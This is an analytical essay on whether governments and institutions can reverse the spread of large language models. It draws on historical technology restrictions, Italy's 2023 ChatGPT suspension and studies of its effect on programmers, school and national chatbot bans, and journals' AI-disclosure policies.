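Germany abandoned nuclear power, which supplied about 30% of its electricity in 2000. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but after the Fukushima accident in Japan months later, it reversed the extension and shut eight reactors. Nuclear power's share of electricity fell from 22% in 2010 to about 6% in 2022, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

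Germany's nuclear phase-out didn't reduce the country's electricity use, because other sources replaced the lost output. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, found that coal and imported power replaced most of it in the years after 2011. Wind and solar have since grown enough for renewables to supply more than half the country's electricity. The phase-out shows that a rich democracy can close down a working technology at considerable cost. However, other countries kept building reactors, and world nuclear output reached a record in 2024.

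In the United States, the growth of nuclear power slowed and then stopped, but it was not reversed, because existing plants mostly kept running. According to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. In 1973 the government expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts argues that increasingly strict regulation made new plants uneconomical.

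Europe never widely adopted genetically modified crops. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 it has let member states opt out of growing those it approves. More than half did so. European farmers grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. Its area peaked at about 150,000 hectares in 2013. By comparison, farmers worldwide planted about 190 million hectares of modified crops in 2019.

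Europe restricts the growing of genetically modified crops, but it still imports about 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly from modified plants, to feed its livestock. Its restrictions therefore moved much of the cultivation abroad. A country that banned LLMs could likewise keep buying software, films and reports made with them abroad.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

People who believe that a society can undo a technology have long favoured the example of Japan. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that the Japanese turned away from firearms after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. By 1637, Japanese guns were arguably better than Europe's. Kirkus Reviews called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin concluded that a society can have a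 no-growth economy and still be prosperous and civilised, but Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, could not see how the story proved this.

Historians of Japan reject Perrin's account of guns disappearing from the country. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, brings together their findings from local records. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain, the territory of one feudal lord, owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so the number rose in the same period that Perrin describes guns disappearing. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had only 200.

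The Sword Hunt of 1588, the supposed start of Japan's gun ban, ordered villagers to hand over firearms and other weapons, but in practice officials mostly wanted to stop them carrying swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer, and villages controlled who could have them. When one man asked to keep his gun for another year, the village judged him selfish and gave it to someone more trustworthy.

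People in Tokugawa Japan largely stopped using guns against each other. The shogunate, Japan's military government, threatened to destroy any village that used them in disputes over land or water, and lords and villagers informally agreed not to shoot at each other, even during uprisings. The long civil wars had also ended, so armies needed fewer guns and the main gunmaking towns produced fewer. Tokugawa Japan is therefore a better precedent for limiting how a technology is used than for reversing its spread.

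Japanese civilians lost their guns during the American-led occupation after the Second World War. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had confiscated 11,916 handguns, 395,891 rifles and 384,212 hunting rifles. Foreign troops inspected homes, and the police helped spread rumours that anyone caught with weapons would face a court martial. The general ban on civilian ownership remains in force, with exceptions such as licensed hunting guns. This reversal has lasted, but it required military defeat and foreign occupation to begin.

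### How far use fell and what replaced it

| Technology | Use before | Use after | How long the change lasted | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, United States | 42% of adults in the mid-1960s | 9% in 2025 | Six decades, and still falling | Partly e-cigarettes, partly nothing |
| Alcohol, United States | Pre-Prohibition level | About 30% of that level, then 60–70% | Prohibition lasted nearly 14 years; drinking recovered about a decade later | Illegal alcohol |
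| Ozone-depleting chemicals, worldwide | 1990 level | About 2% of that level | More than three decades | Other chemicals |
| Nuclear power, Germany | About 30% of electricity in 2000 | None since April 2023 | No reactor has reopened | Coal and imports, later mostly renewables |
| Modified crops, European Union | Almost none | At most about 150,000 hectares | Since the 1990s | Conventional crops and imports |
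| Firearms, Tokugawa Japan | Common in war and in villages | Still common in villages, rare in fighting | More than two centuries | Nothing, because the wars had ended |

The two technologies that came closest to disappearing, CFCs and German nuclear power, had replacements that did the same job for the final user. Cigarettes are the only product in this section that large numbers of people gave up without a replacement, and that took two generations and strong evidence that smoking was killing them. Readers might not miss some uses of LLMs, such as bulk articles written to attract advertising, but a programmer who uses an LLM to finish a day's work in an hour would need a replacement.

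### Railways, printing and the difference between delay and reversal

None of these products is a general-purpose technology, although nuclear plants help to supply electricity, which is one. Rulers have also tried to hold back general-purpose technologies, and some succeeded for a while. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that absolute monarchs often resisted new industry because they feared they would lose power if the economy changed. Francis I of Austria refused to support a northern railway "lest the revolution might come into the country". Russia's finance minister, Egor Kankrin, opposed railways, and only one short line was running there until 1842.

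Neither policy lasted. Austria's first steam line opened in 1837, two years after Francis died. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, partly because it struggled to supply its troops, and then began building railways in earnest. Its network grew from about 1,600 kilometres in 1860 to more than 50,000 in 1900. Competition between states ended the tsars' policy, much as Amodei expects it to defeat any attempt to stop AI.

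Printing was slow to reach Ottoman Muslims. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the sultan forbade them to print in Arabic in 1485, and that İbrahim Müteferrika did not receive permission to open a press until 1727. He printed only 17 books, and his family printed another seven before giving up in 1797. However, the historian Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), finds little reliable evidence that the early bans existed. If she is right, readers may have preferred manuscripts, and custom may have delayed printing more than law did. Printing became common in the empire during the nineteenth century.

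Late adoption is normal even when nobody forbids a technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, though the lags have become shorter. *Five Facts You Need to Know about Technology Diffusion* (2006), by Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito, found that for a typical technology the gap between countries shrank by about 4% a year, a rate that halves the gap in about 17 years. A ban that held a country back for a decade or two could therefore have little lasting effect.

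*Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009) argues that resistance matters most when a new technology competes with a close predecessor, because the predecessor's producers have something to lose. Translators and illustrators are in those producers' position today.

All of these examples concern delaying a technology's spread. Reversal, which means reducing a technology's use after it has spread, is usually harder. Stopping the first railway would have upset only a few promoters' plans, but a tsar who wanted to remove the railways in 1900 would have needed another way to feed the cities that depended on them. AI Impacts draws a similar distinction: "Regulation to prevent innovation is much easier than regulation to prevent proliferation". It notes that once a technology exists, other countries can copy the design and already know that it works. It is too late to prevent the initial spread of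 LLMs, though governments could still delay later models.

Even a successful delay may not last. If law or war pauses a technology while the inputs it needs keep improving, progress may be unusually fast once the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers this possibility.

### Has any general-purpose technology gone backwards?

Most general-purpose technologies that declined did so because something better arrived. Factories gave up steam engines for electric motors, and cars and tractors replaced working horses. Financial failure has rarely been enough to end such a technology. Railways and the internet both survived crashes that ruined many of their investors.

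Richard Bulliet showed in *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975) that wheeled transport largely disappeared from the Middle East for more than a thousand years. People there gave it up because pack camels carried goods more cheaply and didn't need good roads. A society can therefore abandon a technology that looks more advanced if another method works better in local conditions.

Technologies have also disappeared with nothing better to replace them when a whole economy collapsed. The potter's wheel went out of use in most of Britain after Roman rule ended in the fifth century, and people made cruder pots by hand because they had lost the markets and towns that made the wheel worthwhile. They did not set out to abandon it, and nobody would choose economic collapse as a way to reverse the spread of large language models.

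There seems to be no clear case of a society that widely adopted a general-purpose technology and then chose to give it up without a better replacement. This is evidence against the near-disappearance of LLMs, but weaker evidence than it first appears. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists only about two dozen such technologies in all of human history. People also tend to call a technology general-purpose only after it has lasted. If LLM use collapsed in the 2030s, historians would probably say that LLMs had never been a general-purpose technology, so the record would still contain no reversals.

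### Is restraint commoner than people think?

Some researchers think lists of famous inventions are misleading because they leave out technologies that people decided not to build or use. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember failures of arms control better than technologies that were never built. Observers also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Elsewhere, Maas has described a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further analysis.

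AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks more closely at three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering here means releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which AI Impacts estimates could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran none until several vaccines already had approval.

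The group attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially when regulation backs them up. It also points to regulators' incentives, since they take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Restricting deployment also slows a technology's development, because builders learn less and costs fall more slowly. American nuclear plants were getting cheaper with experience until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition interrupted the decline in costs.

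Norms against research can also be fragile. For decades climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold.

The weakest part of this research is its selection of cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes a method in which researchers brainstorm, ask others, search related writing and then pick a promising example. This is a sensible way to find out whether restraint is possible, but not for measuring how common restraint is, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people did pursue. Most of the other entries in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, including CFCs and genetically modified crops, are "plausible" cases that the group has not investigated.

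Maas's long list of examples includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Japanese historians say never happened. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to the view that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation.

It is also often unclear who was tempted to use these technologies. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier saves many lives, but most of that value goes to the public, not the manufacturer. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. By contrast, a person who saves an hour by using an LLM usually keeps at least part of the benefit, and the supplier collects a fee.

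Advocates of halting AI development accept some of these limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a global halt, concedes that past cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful. Maas notes that several conditions that made restraint easier in the past are weaker or missing for AI, such as a long delay before any profitable use, a single institution in charge and public aversion. Public aversion to AI has grown since he wrote, but so has the number of profitable uses.

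Many of these advocates aren't asking people to give up LLMs. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could ban advanced AI research because they already restrict many other industries. It says people could keep using ChatGPT under such a ban. Most of its precedents involve preventing a future technology or licensing an existing one, so they offer little guidance on how to make a billion people stop using something they already have.

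Comin and Hobijn's data overrepresent technologies that spread, which is the opposite bias from the lists of restraint. Statistical offices count railways and telephones because so many people adopted them, and they rarely keep two centuries of records on a product that failed. A fairer estimate would start with technologies that contemporaries considered promising, chosen without regard to whether they later succeeded, and track what happened to all of them.

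## What happened when governments and schools banned chatbots

Since late 2022 a few governments and school districts have taken chatbots away from people who were already using them. A sudden ban works as a natural experiment because researchers can compare people who lost access with similar people elsewhere who kept it. The best-studied case is Italy, which went without ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023.

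### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's four findings. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms required them to be at least 13. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had infringed five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and limited the processing under Article 58 while it investigated.

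Italy's order applied only to OpenAI, which switched off access itself. Altman wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Italian users risked no penalty for getting around the block, so their only new obstacle was finding a way to do so.

OpenAI and the Garante met by videoconference on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, and give people in Italy tools to object to this and to have false statements about them corrected or erased. It had to cite users' consent or its own "legitimate interest", rather than its contract with them, as the legal basis for training on their data. Users had to state their age before gaining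 access. The suspension would end if OpenAI met these and the other most urgent conditions by 30 April. A plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media could come later.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the Garante lifted the ban because OpenAI had agreed to more transparency and more rights for users. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists changes including an online opt-out form, a longer privacy policy and a "welcome back" page that linked to the policy.

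The legal case lasted much longer than the ban. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it had not carried out the information campaign. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court ruled that the Irish regulator had taken over responsibility for OpenAI before the Garante reached its decision, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

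Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no European authority other than Italy's Garante has issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. It still counts the Garante's 2023 ban as a success because the ban forced changes within weeks to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The ban did work as a way of bargaining over privacy, but the Garante was not trying to reduce LLM use among Italians, and it let the service return as soon as OpenAI met its conditions.

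### How researchers measured the effect

Only OpenAI could see how much Italians used ChatGPT, so economists looked for changes in people's work while it was unavailable. They chose programmers because GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, records the time of every change to a public project.

The largest study is *Beyond Code*, by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025). They collected 16 weeks of activity from 88,022 developers, 21,151 in Italy, 53,918 in France and 12,953 in Portugal. The data cover the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. For each developer, they counted new projects, changes to code and proposals to change other people's code.

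The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, because programmers everywhere may work more or less in April than in February. In a made-up example, developers in Italy, France and Portugal all average 10 contributions a week before the ban. During it, the French and Portuguese averages rise to 11 and the Italian average to 10.3. Without the ban, the Italians would presumably have reached 11 too, so the estimated effect of the ban is a 6.4% reduction in their output.

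This comparison assumes that, without the ban, Italian developers would have followed the same trend as French and Portuguese developers, which nobody can observe directly. To support that assumption, the researchers matched developers with similar accounts and habits, adjusted for public holidays, and checked that the groups had not been drifting apart in the eight weeks before the ban. Even with thousands of Italian developers in the data, any study of the ban could mistake the effect of another nationwide disruption that month for the effect of the ban, because only one country was affected.

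### What the studies found

Bonabi and colleagues found that Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' output by 6.4% overall and by 8.7% in the first week. Almost all of the decline came from the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, whose output dropped by 15.2%. More experienced developers showed no significant change. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for this is weaker. Once ChatGPT came back, average output returned to its earlier level.

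David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, had studied the same ban while it was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they followed over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about 50% on the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably spent those two days looking for a way round the block. The 50% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from roughly 10% to 90%, and their three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

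A year later they replaced that paper with one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses data on more than 36,000 users to compare the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians resolved fewer issues (bug reports and requests). Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. The two economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to repair. When they corrected for the number of comparisons, the rise in beginners' output became doubtful, but the rise in accepted changes did not.

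| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time under the ban | Five working days | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a user released software that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of contributions a week |
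| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two days, then normal | No significant change | Down 6.4%, and 8.7% in the first week |
| Experience | Fall concentrated among accounts opened before 2016 | Newer users' output up about 10% for two days | Newest users' output down 15.2% |

The studies disagree even about whether beginners gained or lost. Bonabi and colleagues explain this by arguing that software takes weeks to design, write and test, so a few days are too short to show the harm. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their largest drop came in the first week, which covers nearly the same days as the 2024 paper.

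The measures also differ. If a researcher records only whether a programmer did any work each day, a day with 20 changes counts the same as a day with 10. But Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used counts. They also defined beginners differently. Their less experienced group includes everyone who opened an account in 2017 or later, which was about half the sample, and some of those people had been on the site for six years. Such a broad group might hide a loss among true beginners, but it wouldn't turn the loss into a gain. The disagreement is still unexplained, so it would be unwise to rely much on either figure for beginners.

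### Getting round the ban

Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. The usual way is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country so that the user appears to be there. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban, using the other EU countries for comparison. On the first working day after the ban began, searches were 52.2 points higher than that estimate. The points are on an index that Google scales to each country's own searches, so they don't measure the share of Italians who searched for VPNs. The effect faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed.

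The study also covered Tor, a free network that hides where its users are by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Ordinary use of Tor barely changed, but use of Tor "bridges", entry points that do not appear on any public list, rose by about 9.4%. This is odd because bridges help people whose internet provider blocks Tor, whereas in Italy OpenAI itself turned visitors away, and it could not tell whether a visitor had entered Tor by a bridge. The rise in VPN searches is better evidence that people tried to get around the block, though those who searched did not necessarily reach OpenAI's site.

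Because some people got round the ban, its effect on output looks smaller than it would have been with full compliance. Bonabi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by studying only the first week, assuming that few people would have found a VPN by then. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that many people found one quickly. Employers may have limited the problem more than the choice of a short period did, because many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their machines.

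Users could also have moved to another model. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible during the ban, but Bonabi and colleagues correctly reply that Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. They conclude that Italians had no other general-purpose LLM. But Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, was open to Italians who had got past its waiting list, and one Italian programmer put up a substitute called PizzaGPT. Programmers could also pay for GitHub Copilot, an LLM that completes code. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. The gap is too small to be statistically convincing, but it is what one would expect if some people had switched.

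None of these studies measured how much Italians used LLMs. The 6.4% fall could mean that every developer lost a little output, or that a fifth of developers lost 32% and the rest lost none. All three papers cover only public code and follow it for only a few weeks, at a time when ChatGPT had few rivals. If a government suspended one chatbot today, most users would switch to another within minutes, so total use would probably fall less than in 2023. A ban on every LLM would probably reduce output far more than in 2023, because people now depend on LLMs for much more of their work.

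### Schools tried twice

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. The bans did not last, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" the chatbot's potential, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules. In March 2024 Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, which later failed.

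The districts changed course in September 2026. New York announced a one-year pause on student use of AI through eighth grade (about age 13 or 14). Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reports that the pause covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's pupils. It exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. High schools may still make limited use of AI, for example to teach students how it works. Teachers may not use AI for grading. Days before classes began, the city had not said which tools the ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

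Los Angeles went further and barred students of every age from using AI tools. The ban runs for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). Software now blocks every generative AI tool on district-issued student laptops and tablets, and the announcement surprised parents and the school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

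The bans have probably cut use during lessons a good deal, because the blocking software works whether or not anyone chooses to comply. But Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, points out that a student who cannot open a chatbot on a school laptop can open one at home on a personal account. Neither district appears to have published figures on how use at home has changed. Reports from the autumn consist mostly of opinion, which LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) describes as mixed among both experts and students.

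School bans could raise or lower chatbot use at home. Students might save their questions for the evening. But in a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, American parents valued AI less when fewer other teenagers used it, so a citywide ban, unlike a ban in one classroom, might also reduce demand outside school.

New York's rules would let researchers test whether a school ban reduces chatbot use at home. The ban applies to eighth-graders but not ninth-graders, who are close in age and live in the same neighbourhoods. If home use fell over the year among eighth-graders compared with ninth-graders, and there was no such gap in 2025, the ban would be the most likely cause. High schools face limits of their own, so the comparison would be less clear. Researchers would also need records from phones or chatbot companies, since pupils have a reason to under-report their use in a survey.

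### Countries that keep foreign chatbots out

Some countries have never had open access to ChatGPT. In 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky listed China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among them. OpenAI had chosen not to offer the service in several of these countries, including China, where the state's internet filter also blocks it.

China's government wanted its people to use LLMs, provided it could control the models' output. Rules that took effect in August 2023 required companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering a chatbot to the public. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of that month, and products from ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others followed. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025.

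China's block kept out foreign chatbots and left the market to domestic substitutes, whose use then doubled in six months. This shows that a determined state can decide which chatbots most of its people use. China has not tried to make people give up chatbots altogether, so its example doesn't show whether a state could do that.

For most of the year after ChatGPT's release, though, China had neither official access to ChatGPT nor a widely available domestic chatbot. *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) searched scientific papers posted online before publication for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". By August 2023, about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT use. Use was about 7.7% higher in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, including China and Russia, than in countries where it was available. This difference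 appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot became widely available.

Part of the reason may be that scientists in those countries more often have to write in a foreign language. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. But scientists are not typical users, because they are good with computers, many already use VPNs to reach foreign websites, and publishing in English can advance their careers. A block that fails to stop them may still stop people who would use a chatbot only occasionally.

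Democracies have also blocked individual chatbots. South Korea halted new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 over privacy and let them resume in April, much as Italy had done with ChatGPT in 2023. Italy's order against DeepSeek has lasted far longer than its ChatGPT ban. It was issued in January 2025 and was still in force in March 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight and its competitors remain available, so the ban probably has very little effect on how much Italians use LLMs.

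### Privacy law and the disappearance of apps

Researchers have better measurements of the effects of some other digital restrictions. GDPR, the law behind Italy's order, applied across the European Union from May 2018. It made handling personal data more expensive and legally risky, but did not ban mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of them, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

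The third of apps that disappeared accounted for less than a third of app use, because most of them, like most apps, had very few users. The researchers estimate that the law lowers total app use by about a third in the long run, but this number comes from an economic model that compares two hypothetical markets, one with the law and one without. The estimated drop mostly reflects popular apps that developers never created, rather than people using their phones less in 2018. The study also has no unaffected comparison group, because developers sell most apps worldwide and the law affected them everywhere.

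If the LLM market responded in the same way, a costly regulation would drive out some small suppliers while the large ones stayed. Italy's nine conditions fit this pattern. OpenAI met the urgent ones in under three weeks, which a company of five people might not have managed. Governments would then have fewer suppliers to deal with if they later wanted to restrict LLMs further.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

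Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account, even those who already had one. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Children and their parents face no penalty.

In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is nearly two for each of the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. The number shows that large companies will act quickly against their own customers when the fine is high enough. But it is a poor measure of how much less time children spend on social media. Some of the accounts were probably idle, a child can open a new one with a false date of birth, and anyone can watch YouTube without logging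 in. Children can also move to messaging and gaming services that the law doesn't cover.

Chatbots would be harder to restrict this way because they stay useful to a teenager whose friends have lost access, and because the state has no company to fine when a model runs on a family's own computer.

### What a lasting ban would have to show

To show that a ban can reduce LLM use, researchers would need to measure total use. Suppose people in a country send chatbots 100 million requests a day, 80 million of them to one popular service, and the government bans that service. Requests to it fall to 10 million, all through VPNs, while requests to rivals rise from 20 million to 55 million, and another 5 million go to models on people's own machines. The banned service has lost almost 90% of its traffic, but total use has fallen by only 30%, so measuring that service alone would make the ban look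 about three times as effective as it was.

No single source has complete records of this kind. Chatbot companies know how many requests they receive but not where a VPN user lives. Internet providers can see that a customer visited a chatbot but not what happens on a private computer. Software on volunteers' phones and laptops could record all of it, if the sample included people who would hide their chatbot use. No ban so far has included this kind of monitoring.

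The fall in LLM use would also have to last. Drinking rebounded within several years under Prohibition, and Italy's four-week ban was too short to show whether LLM use would do the same. A year would be a reasonable minimum, and several would be better, because a ban gets easier to evade as VPNs become simpler to use and the models that fit on a laptop improve. But habits, skills and businesses might also adjust to life without LLMs, which would make the ban less of a burden and reduce the temptation to break it.

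A fair test would need a ban that covered every supplier, including domestic ones, and was enforced against any that kept selling. It would also need a comparison with similar places that had no ban, since use might rise or fall for other reasons. The most revealing measurement might be how much people used chatbots after the ban ended. If use immediately returned to its old level, as Italian programmers' output did, the ban would have suppressed use without changing demand. If use stayed low, as drinking did for some years after Prohibition ended in 1933, that would be reason to think a temporary ban can permanently change a norm.

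## Rules against AI text in journals, encyclopedias and software projects

Journals, encyclopedias and software projects cannot stop their contributors from using chatbots, as Italy and the American school districts tried to do, but they can decide what to accept. Their rules write down a social norm against AI text. Many of these organizations publish what they accept, so outsiders can check whether contributors comply.

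Much of the pressure for these rules comes from slop, the common word for low-quality AI output produced in bulk and Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025. The main complaint is that a chatbot can write a plausible paper or bug report in minutes, while an expert may need hours to find out that it is worthless. Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) belongs to a series of essays about this problem in mathematics. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that AI-written papers are inundating the boards of many journals in the field.

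Bad work used to be easier to spot because it was often badly written. Avi Staiman, who runs an editing company for academics, wrote in the scholarly publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that editors now spend considerable time sifting out poor AI-generated papers, which they can't always recognise at first glance. One reviewer commented below the article that he had recently rejected three such papers for top journals. He said another reviewer of one of the papers had pasted in a general paragraph from a chatbot and recommended acceptance.

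Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a year, spends six hours checking each, and publishes 30. It then spends 20 hours on checking for each paper it publishes. If 300 worthless papers also arrive, and an editor can reject each in an hour, that rises to 30 hours. The people who sent the 300 papers bear none of this burden, so it doesn't affect their decision to use a chatbot. Rules against AI text are partly an attempt to make them bear it.

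### Disclosure rules in journals

Most journals permit AI use but require authors to disclose it. According to *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), the publisher Wiley requires authors to disclose generative AI that substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, but exempts basic help with spelling and grammar. Elsevier also requires disclosure, and wants authors to report any use of AI in the research itself separately, in the methods section. Some publishers ask for less. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) notes that the magazine's own publisher only "encourages" authors to be transparent.

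The largest test of such policies, by two researchers at Peking University, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no AI policy, 27 prohibited AI use, and two allowed it without disclosure.

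LLMs overuse certain words, which makes it easier to estimate what share of thousands of abstracts they helped write than to tell whether they helped write a particular one. Suppose a word appears in 10% of abstracts that people wrote alone and in 50% of those that an LLM rewrote. If it appears in 18% of this month's abstracts, the best estimate is that an LLM rewrote a fifth of them, since a fifth of 50% plus four-fifths of 10% is 18%. He and Bu applied maximum likelihood estimation to many words at once, looking for the share of AI text that made the observed frequencies most likely. Three other methods showed similar trends.

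AI text increased rapidly from 2023, and its growth rate did not differ significantly between journals with and without an AI policy. It grew fastest in the physical sciences, in open-access journals and in countries where English is not the main language, especially China. Having a policy made no clear difference within any of these groups either.

He and Bu also searched the full text of 164,579 papers for disclosures. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but even then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the disclosures came from the roughly 70% of journals that had a policy, which is about what one would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure.

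Despite the paper's title, most of these policies were not meant to curb AI use. A disclosure rule reduces use only if some authors would rather do without AI than admit to it. Authors could also use AI without disclosing it, and the figures suggest that most of them did. Only 27 journals had bans, too few for He and Bu to test separately, so they grouped those journals with the ones that required disclosure.

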